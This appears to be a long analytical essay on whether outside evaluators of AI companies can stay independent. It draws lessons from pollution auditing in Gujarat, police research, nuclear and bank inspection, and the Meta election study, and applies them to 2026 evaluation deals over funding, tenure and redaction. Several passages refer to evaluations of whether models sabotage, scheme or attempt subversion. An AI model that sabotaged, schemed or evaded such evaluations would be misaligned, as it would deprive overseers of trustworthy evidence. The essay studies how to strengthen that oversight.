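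Researchers who study regulation use the term "capture" for the drift of an observer's judgement towards the interests or outlook of the organisation observed. Money is the most obvious cause, because a company that pays an assessor can stop paying. An unpaid assessor may still hope for a job or another invitation. People who spend months together also tend to become friends, and people dislike publishing something that could keep a friend from being promoted. Observers can also adopt the company's outlook without liking anyone there. An observer who wrote "nobody had read the test results" in the second week might describe the same situation in the eighth month as "routine review, no issues".

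A company can also get a mild report by choosing a lenient assessor, without influencing what that assessor thinks. If ten equally honest assessors differ in how strict they are and the company picks the most lenient, the public will read the mildest of ten possible reports, even though the assessor wrote exactly what they believed.

These problems need different remedies. Moving observers to a different developer every year makes friendships with staff less of a problem, but it doesn't help if the observers' employer needs the contract.

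### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about payment and selection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

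The existing system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

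The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
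4. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

The auditors knew there would be repeat visits but not which readings would be checked. If readings were chosen for checking independently of one another, an auditor who invented ten would have had about an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many reported readings fell just below that limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

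About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeat measurements would have less effect on an auditor who still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

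AI companies differ from these factories in important ways. A second team can test the same wastewater to check the auditor's reading, but no instrument can measure whether an engineer felt able to object in a meeting, so it would be hard to pay observers for accuracy. Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. And nobody has accused the AI evaluators of 2026 of inventing data, which is much cruder than leaving out an awkward paragraph.

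Still, Gujarat's old system shows that two popular safeguards can fail. The three-year limit did not stop the false reporting, probably because an auditor who lost one lenient client still wanted to attract the next. Openness about the conflict of interest gave readers reason to distrust the reports, but it didn't make the reports better. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely reviewed them.

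### A criminologist in the commissioner's inner circle

Being close to an organisation can also make research more useful to it. The criminologist Anthony Braga had studied gun violence with the Boston police since 1994. *Embedded Criminologists in Police Departments* (Braga, 2013) describes how his role changed after Edward Davis, whom he knew from research in nearby Lowell, became commissioner. In 2007, Davis made him chief policy adviser and used the department's budget to buy half of his working time from Harvard University. Braga got a workspace in the commissioner's office, a police email address and a pass to the department's buildings. He writes that Davis chose him for his expertise and, "most importantly, because he trusted me".

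Braga could raise research findings while police commanders were still deciding. As they planned regular meetings to hold managers accountable for crime figures, he told them that similar meetings elsewhere had tended to produce quick reactions, such as flooding an area with patrols. The planners began to add features that would encourage officers to deal with the causes of crime instead. An outsider's report might have contained the same finding but arrived after the decision or gone unread.

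Braga remained influential after that job. Eng, writing in a Northeastern University student newspaper, reports that Braga later co-wrote a study of Boston's homicide unit with a senior police official. The department had given the unit more detectives and training, and the unit's rate of solving homicides rose by 10%. The department credited Braga and his colleagues with helping.

But Braga also helped run the organisation he studied. He joined what he calls the "inner circle" that advised Davis on policy, personnel and spending. One of his first tasks was to help design a programme that put teams of officers on foot and on bicycles in 13 violent areas. He taught some of the officers' training sessions and took part in meetings about what the teams should do next. He and his colleagues then evaluated the programme and found that it reduced violent crime by 17% compared with similar areas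 without a team.

That figure may well be right. The evaluation matched the areas statistically and found no sign that crime had simply moved to neighbouring streets. But the commanders had not chosen the 13 areas at random, so the researchers had to decide which other areas were similar enough to compare. Somebody who helped design a programme, and whose boss staked his reputation on it, is poorly placed to make that decision. Sharing the raw data with a team that had never worked for Davis would have been a simple check.

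Braga maintains that embedded criminologists keep their scientific objectivity. He also says that older partnerships sometimes ran into conflict when researchers reported that a programme had not prevented crime, because the police could take this as a personal failure and find the academics' scepticism irritating. His approach probably improves policing, but an auditor has to be willing to report bad news, and Braga's method works partly by making him a colleague of the police. His post also depended on one man, Davis, and ended when Davis retired in November 2013.

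### Inspectors who live near the plant

Bak-Coleman (2026) observes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the proposal for embedded evaluators borrows from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require each plant to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector normally stays at one plant for no more than seven years. Plants help pay for their inspectors, because the NRC recovers most of its budget through mandatory fees on nuclear operators, but they cannot choose the inspectors or withhold payment when they dislike the findings.

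On paper, this is much stronger than anything AI companies have offered, but it did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked on site. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and so had inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The failure did not require corrupting the inspectors, because they and their superiors shared the operator's good opinion of the plant.

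Bank supervision is a clearer case of capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks it supervises. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that many were afraid to contradict their superiors and deferred too much to the banks. One person told him they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

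Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* investigated together in 2014. In one recording, examiners discussed a deal that a senior colleague had described as legal but shady. Although the examiners had legal powers to demand documents, one of them worried that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from volunteering information in future.

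The Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and denied firing Segarra for her findings. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, which didn't settle who was right about Goldman. The recordings come from one employee on one team, and she chose what to record. Beim's report is harder for the Fed to reject, since the Fed commissioned it and he reached his conclusions two years before Segarra arrived.

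A legal right of access protects a bank examiner from the bank, but not from the examiner's own managers. An AI evaluator whose employer wanted to keep a developer happy could have the same problem. One protection would be to let observers publish a dissent when their organisation changes a finding, as appeal court judges can.

### Independence by permission

Researchers can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside academics work with its staff on a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas led the academic team. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that refusing Facebook's money "was crucial to our independence". But the company paid the costs of the people who took part in the experiments.

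According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, an initiative that arranges partnerships between companies and universities, recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta. The two then invited fellow members of the initiative to join them, and nearly all agreed. This kept Meta at a distance from the choice, but the resulting team already favoured working with companies.

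Michael Wagner, a communication professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the researchers throughout the project and published his assessment in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first results. He judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was not a model for future work because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained this conclusion in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

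His main objection, reported in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, was that Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds. The academics could refuse to sign a conclusion they thought was wrong, but they couldn't look for a problem in data that Meta hadn't offered. He also thought Meta's business interests might have affected the order of the work. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he describes how Meta's researchers pushed to finish the experiments on users' feeds first, believing these were unlikely to show large effects. With that order, the public would hear the reassuring results first even if every paper was accurate.

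Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the academics were completely independent of the company. It also quotes Wagner's summary of the results, that changing people's feeds did not reduce polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, went further, presenting the studies as part of a growing body of evidence that the platforms' key features do little political harm. The academics disagreed with that reading, according to a Tech Policy Press article on the company's "aggressive spin".

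The academics maintained that they had the final say over their conclusions. Several people involved told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that the project had shown how valuable such data could be, but they too warned against using it as a model. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and Wagner himself found that Meta had largely kept its promises. They disagree about how much weight to give promises that the company could have broken at any time.

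Meta controlled the news feed as well as the data. In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that during the study period, the company had temporarily changed the feed to limit misinformation around the election. This may have made the ordinary feed look less harmful than it usually was. Meta had announced such emergency measures publicly and may have had good reasons for them, but the academics could not make it keep the feed the same while they studied it.

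None of the AI assessments announced in 2026 has an equivalent of Wagner, though one would be cheap to add. When Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power, a person in that role could have recorded the reasons Anthropic gave and how hard METR argued. METR could describe this itself, but it might be less candid because it wants to be invited back.

### Who pays the evaluators of 2026

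On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic says it is paying because no such source exists yet.

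The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group built around its Claude models and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues would have to explain this to clients they had recommended it to.

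The direct payments are probably a smaller problem. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% to annual revenue. Accenture is less likely than a small nonprofit to need the evaluation money. It also doesn't depend on one developer, since it signed a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But it depends on companies wanting to buy AI, and a frightening report about any leading model could hurt that business.

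Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet that test. In an open letter published on the same day as the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company, a standard Accenture clearly fails.

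According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of how fast AI was speeding up research there, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Free use can be worth a lot, as the theft of METR's computing credits showed. METR could probably manage without such gifts, since in August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it could not replace its access to the company, which only Anthropic can grant.

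Donations carry risks as well. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts had no conditions, Transluce took no money from the companies, and it had done no paid evaluations. But it is now assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor. A sceptic could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on OpenAI or too gentle on the industry as a whole. There's no evidence of either, and we know the figures only because Transluce published them.

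Goodfire has a weaker claim to independence. Its work at OpenAI mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so in that respect it resembles Braga in Boston more than an auditor. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that if Anthropic still has its stake, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the arrangement. No public information suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

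### Job offers and former employers

Hope of a future job may affect independence more than any fee, because AI companies pay some of the highest salaries in the world. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which Bak-Coleman found in the disclosures METR published with its report. The question in the AEF-1 standard covers only evaluation staff who work for the company at the same time, so METR could accurately answer "No" on its checklist. The question also doesn't cover people who recently left the company. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR contributed to METR's spring report on OpenAI and three other companies, and the report's checklist did not mention the move.

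Other fields have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines must count ties to a company as relevant if its product competes with the one they are discussing. Specialists with such ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also argues that evaluators, AI companies and charities belong to one small network. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if people with money in oil companies funded a group that inspected those companies. He is a sharp critic of this whole movement and dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", so some readers will discount his argument. But the test in METR's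 own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict would trust the assessment less, and many people probably would in the case of the job talks.

If evaluators could not use anyone who had worked at a leading AI developer in the past four years, they would lose many of the people who best understand how those companies train models. It would make more sense to bar people from assessing a company while they are discussing a job with it, and to let recent employees advise but not write the conclusions. These conflicts of interest are less common among social scientists, because fewer of them have worked for AI developers or expect to.

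Evaluators can also be biased against the company. Many donors who fund evaluators are worried about AI, so an alarming report might attract more money than a reassuring one. An observer who fears being seen as captured by the company might also describe an ordinary mistake as a scandal. Paying evaluators the same whatever they find would help with both kinds of bias, but only if the people who award the next grant also ignore the findings.

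### Pools, levies and public money

Anthropic is right that pooled or government funding would be better, but the details of such a scheme would matter a great deal.

| Who pays | Who could cut off the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment | The company | It can choose a lenient assessor and drop a strict one. |
| Donors | The donors | They may own shares in AI companies or hold strong views about AI risk. |
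| Several developers, through a voluntary fund | Any developer that leaves | The developers may control the fund's board. |
| All large developers, through a compulsory fee | The legislature | It needs a law, and companies can lobby to weaken it. |
| Taxpayers | The government | A new administration can cancel it. |

In principle, a compulsory fee seems best because companies pay without gaining control, as American nuclear operators do. Good funding doesn't guarantee good inspection, however, as the failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant showed. Public grants have also proved useful. The US Justice Department paid for the Project on Policing Neighborhoods, so its observers did not depend on the police for their wages. But politicians control the money under both arrangements, and an observer whose findings embarrassed a company close to the government might not get another grant.

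A voluntary fund could start soonest. If a ten-person observation team costs $5 million a year, including secure computers and legal advice, the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend would pay for 40 teams, far more than the industry could currently staff. Anthropic could put some of this money into a fund with an independent board now and invite its competitors to join. The fund wouldn't really be a pool with only one contributor, but Anthropic would at least give up the power to choose who gets paid.

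The fund would also have to choose the assessors, since the Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment. Too few assessors are qualified to study AI companies for a pure lottery to work, and a team studying a training run needs some knowledge of training methods. But the fund could draw at random from the three or four organisations suited to each job. A company could object to one of them for a stated security reason, which the fund would publish in general terms.

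A version of the Gujarat repeat visits would also be possible. Meetings can't be repeated, but a second observer from a different organisation could attend a random fifth of them and write separate notes. If one observer recorded objections that the other had missed or softened, the fund would have a reason to look more closely. This would add roughly a fifth to observation time, and staff would have to accept another outsider in the room.

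### How long observers should stay

The stays agreed in 2026 are short, from six weeks for Transluce to four months for Apollo Research. Few people would come to see everything as the company does in that time, though a New York Fed employee's account suggests it can happen in three weeks. The organisations' relationships with the companies last much longer. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including tests of training to prevent scheming. Sending different people each time would keep individual evaluators from forming loyalties, but Apollo would still want to keep working with OpenAI.

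Long stays give staff time to get used to the observer, but the observer also gets used to how they work. An observer who had spent years with NASA's engineers might have come to accept the damaged shuttle seals just as they did. This problem will soon matter more because Anthropic has promised permanent evaluators.

Staggered postings would preserve some of the benefit. Two observers could each stay for a year, with one replaced every six months. Staff would always know one of the observers, and the other would be new enough to question practices that everyone else had come to accept. The seven-year limit at nuclear plants is probably too long for an AI company, where much of what an inspector learned in the first year would be out of date by the third.

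The team could also test for drift directly. Suppose an observer rates each release review as careful, adequate or hurried, and a colleague who has never visited the company rates the same notes with the dates removed. If the observer's ratings become more favorable over nine months and the colleague's don't, the observer may be losing perspective, or may have learned something true, such as that ten minutes is enough for a minor update. The team can ask the observer to explain the change in writing and let readers judge the explanation. This test works only if the notes stay detailed, because a captured observer may stop writing down things that once seemed strange.

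Observers' later jobs can also affect their independence. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the terms of its pilots. A cooling-off period prevents someone from taking a job at the company straight after assessing it, which removes much of the temptation to please a future employer. But a year's wait could cost a young researcher several hundred thousand dollars in lost salary, so evaluating organisations may have to pay observers more to accept the wait.

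## Who decides what is published

An observer with secure funding and no wish to work for the company may still need its consent to publish. The two sides normally settle this in the contract, before either knows what the observer will find. The company may agree to generous terms because it expects favorable findings, while a researcher who badly wants access may accept restrictions on publishing.

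### From full freedom to a veto

Under the freest terms, observers can publish anything that doesn't break the law or their promises to staff. Factual review lets the company read a draft and point out mistakes, but the observer decides what to change. The US Government Accountability Office works roughly this way, sending draft reports to the agencies it has examined and normally printing their replies. A right of delay lets the company postpone a report for a fixed time, usually to fix a problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. A redaction right lets the company remove material, and a veto lets it block the whole report.

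The terms governing publication affect what readers can infer when a report on a company's releases omits something, such as whether staff read the test results before a release.

| Terms | What the company can do | What the gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | Nothing beyond its ordinary legal rights | The observer found nothing, didn't look, or wanted to protect someone. |
| Factual review | Propose corrections, which the observer can reject | Any of the above, or the company talked the observer out of a finding. |
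| Delay | Hold the report for a fixed time | As under factual review, once the report is out. Before then, readers can infer almost nothing. |
| Redaction, with disclosure | Remove passages, while the observer tells readers that it did | The company may have removed a finding, but only if the observer reports redactions. |
| Redaction, without disclosure | Remove passages without readers knowing | Readers can't tell a removed finding from one that never existed. |
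| Veto | Block the whole report | Readers may not even know that an assessment took place. |

In theory, staying silent should hurt a company. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can reveal what they know truthfully and at no cost. If buyers know this, they will assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, so any seller with better news has a reason to disclose it. The argument fails when the seller may have an innocent reason for silence, and AI developers usually have one because evaluators see trade secrets and security weaknesses.

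A hypothetical example shows how much a veto can distort the published record. Outsiders carry out 100 assessments, and 30 find a serious problem. The companies block 20 of those 30 reports, and 7 of the other 70 to protect trade secrets. Of the 73 published reports, 10 (about 14%) describe a serious problem, compared with 30% of all assessments. Of the 27 blocked reports, 20 (about 74%) describe one. News that a company blocked a report is therefore cause for concern, but the company may be able to keep the assessment itself secret. Announcing assessments beforehand makes that harder. Transluce, for example, set out what it expected to publish about OpenAI weeks before its staff were due to start work.

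### The London police study

London's Metropolitan Police is the model case of an organisation that let researchers in and allowed them to publish unfavourable findings. The force had commissioned the Policy Studies Institute, an independent research body, to study relations between its officers and the public. The subject became far more sensitive in April 1981, when people in Brixton, many of them young and Black, rioted during a police operation that involved stopping and searching hundreds of people.

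The institute's researchers questioned more than 2,000 Londoners and more than 1,700 officers. Stephen Small spent time with a group of young Black people, while David Smith and Jeremy Gray accompanied police officers at work. The institute published the results under its own name in November 1983 as the four-volume *Police and People in London*.

Smith and Gray reported that officers commonly used racist language and that their colleagues mostly accepted it. They also described drinking on duty, contempt for women and long hours of boredom. In the encounters the two researchers watched, officers generally treated Black people better than their talk suggested, although the survey found that the police stopped young Black men far more often than young white men.

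A force with a right to redact could have found excuses to remove the findings on racist language. It could have called the remarks private, unrepresentative, or likely to inflame tension two years after a riot, and none of these objections would have been absurd. The findings on racism stayed in, whatever comments the force made on the drafts.

The study also survived a change of leadership like the one after which Moskos lost his permission to observe recruits in Baltimore. Sir David McNee, the commissioner who had asked for the study, retired in 1982, and his successor, Sir Kenneth Newman, had to respond to it. In 1985 Newman issued a new guide to professional behaviour for the force's officers. Parliament had meanwhile made racially discriminatory behaviour a specific disciplinary offence for police, but Lord Scarman's inquiry into the Brixton riots had already recommended this in 1981,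 so the study deserves little of the credit. In 1999 another public inquiry, into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the force. Publication gave reformers solid evidence, but it didn't make the force change quickly.

### A school and a bank

The British sociologist Maurice Punch studied Dartington Hall, a progressive boarding school in Devon, and traced people who had been pupils there decades earlier. Some had struggled to adjust to life outside the school. The trust behind the school supported the research, and Punch had signed an agreement that gave the trustees a say over publication. They objected to what he wrote, and the dispute lasted years before his book, *Progressive Retreat*, came out in 1977.

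A school depends on its reputation with parents, and the trustees could fairly have said that people who left in the 1940s were poor guides to the school in the 1970s. They could have made that point in a reply printed at the back of the book, but the agreement also let them contest whether the book should be published at all. Punch described the struggle in *The Politics and Ethics of Fieldwork* (1986), but readers of the 1977 book would have had trouble telling how the negotiations had changed the text.

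The bank HSBC had a much more powerful observer. In 2012 HSBC admitted failing to stop money laundering, including by Mexican drug cartels. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted an independent monitor for five years, and in return the US Justice Department put off prosecuting it. The monitor, a former prosecutor named Michael Cherkasky, had a team examine the bank from inside, and early in 2015 he delivered a report of about 1,000 pages. The Justice Department published only a short summary, according to which the bank's progress had been too slow.

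Hubert Moore, an HSBC customer in Pennsylvania with a complaint about his mortgage, wrote to the court asking to see the whole report. In 2016 a judge ordered the release of a redacted version, and both the bank and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that staff and foreign regulators would be less open with the monitor if what they said might become public, and that criminals could use the report to find weak points in the bank's controls. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept the report sealed on the narrower ground that it wasn't a court document, so the public had no right to see it.

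The court therefore never decided whether the reasons for secrecy were good. Both seem reasonable for parts of the report, and an AI developer could give similar reasons for keeping an observer's notes on its staff or defences secret. They are less convincing as reasons to withhold all 1,000 pages, since the judge had planned to let the parties black out the sensitive parts.

### What AI companies promised and what they negotiated

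Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. An engineer would be unlikely to complain to evaluators about a manager while one of those employees was in the room.

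Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The sources are anonymous, and the companies disputed part of their account. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. Anthropic said its previous evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports from new firms while they learn how its models work.

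A developer with the right to sign off on reports can block their publication for as long as it holds that right. New firms do make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these through factual review and leave the final decision to the evaluator. Accenture started only in September, so it would presumably count as a new firm.

METR has better terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Amodei's promise covered only "key findings", and a company can leave a main conclusion intact while removing most of the evidence for it.

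For METR's November report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, are slightly narrower. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This should prevent crude attempts to hide bad news, but it is harder to apply to a fact that is both secret and embarrassing, as the share of computing power spent on safety might be. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that arguments arise because what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. An outside referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle these disputes.

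Both evaluators can tell readers about the cuts. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Each of its two planned reports will also list questions it couldn't assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI described its usual practice to Reuters more loosely, saying reviewers can tell readers when it has made large cuts. But a small cut can matter more than a large one, as with the single sentence about the factor of two that Anthropic left out of its public August risk report.

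### Apollo's rule on staff conversations

OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is sensible for technical facts, because an engineer may misremember which rewards a training run used, and Apollo can check the training data or ask for an official statement. Newspapers often want a second source for much the same reason.

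The rule is a serious obstacle for facts about conduct. If an engineer tells Apollo that she objected to a launch and her manager told her to drop it, there may be no record to check. OpenAI would then have to confirm something embarrassing in writing, which its lawyers would probably advise against. Asking for the attestation would also alert the company that somebody had talked.

The London police study could hardly have reported what it did under such a rule, because much of its evidence on racism was what officers said in front of Smith and Gray, and the force would have had to attest to it. A researcher who hears a remark directly might count as having established it independently, but Apollo's summary of the terms doesn't make this clear. A fairer rule for observers who study conduct would let them publish how many people told them something, and in how many separate conversations,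 with the information labeled as unconfirmed.

### From a few passages to most of the evidence

METR has told readers about redactions since at least the summer of 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. In an online discussion of that evaluation, Lucas Sato said METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of it had affected the conclusions.

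That October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

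Readers learned more from later reviews about what was missing. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR included a synopsis of the report's redactions. It also published its reviews of two successive versions of that report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. For Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR saw five passages that the public version lacked, read a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that drew on unpublished evidence, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

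METR's work for Anthropic's September release of Claude Mythos 5.1 followed a different procedure. The two organisations produced a summary for the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any, but METR's approval means it was willing to stand behind the final wording.

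Anthropic had been redacting its own documents in its risk reports, but in the acceleration assessment it redacted METR's. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it would have evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Brinsa complained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got only the conclusions.

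Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This defence has some merit, because if METR's evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it could help every competitor go faster, just when Amodei is asking the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those competitors, and the company made them while preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and people inside the company may not be able to either.

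The subject of the assessment probably explains much of the increase. Evaluators can discuss whether a model might sabotage its developer without revealing many commercial secrets, but the speed of a company's research is a commercial secret. An observer of release decisions would probably face heavy redaction too, because release dates and internal incidents are among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

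### Whether it is enough to admit the gaps

Because of METR's disclosure, readers know that much of its confidence in its conclusion came from evidence they haven't seen. Without the disclosure, they would have compared the conclusion with the much weaker public evidence and wondered why METR was so confident. In the companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR was able to describe every redaction important to its conclusions, so its readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

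Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about how strong the evidence is and what it supports. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A reader could therefore trust METR's honesty and still suspect that another expert would have reached a different figure from the same material.

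Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's profits without publishing every invoice because they broadly agree on how to add invoices up. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so outsiders need to see the evidence to argue about the method as well as the result. Disclosing limits is therefore a weaker substitute for evidence in AI than in accounting.

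Companies can also present an evaluator's inconclusive result as a favorable one. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo writes that it couldn't determine whether models had attempted subversion, OpenAI could truthfully announce that Apollo had found no attempts. Apollo would do well to put the limitation in the same sentence as the finding, which would make it harder to quote one without the other.

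A second reviewer who took no part in the assessment, but has permission to read the unredacted report, could make some of the checks that disclosure can't allow. The reviewer would judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the company could have published a less precise version of what it removed, such as a range instead of an exact figure. Wagner played a similar role in the Meta election study.

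The second reviewer could also check the redactions for bias. Suppose a draft has 20 passages that favour the company and 20 that don't. If the company removes 4 of the favourable passages and 14 of the unfavourable ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The unfavourable passages may contain more secrets, but the company would have to explain why. Readers would still have to trust someone, but two organisations are less likely to both make a mistake than one is to make it alone, provided the company doesn't choose both.

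Redactions could also expire. An unreleased model's score is a much less valuable secret after eighteen months, when competitors have probably surpassed it. A contract could require the company to restore each passage after a fixed period unless it gave a new reason to withhold it, and let the evaluator publish the number of passages still redacted.

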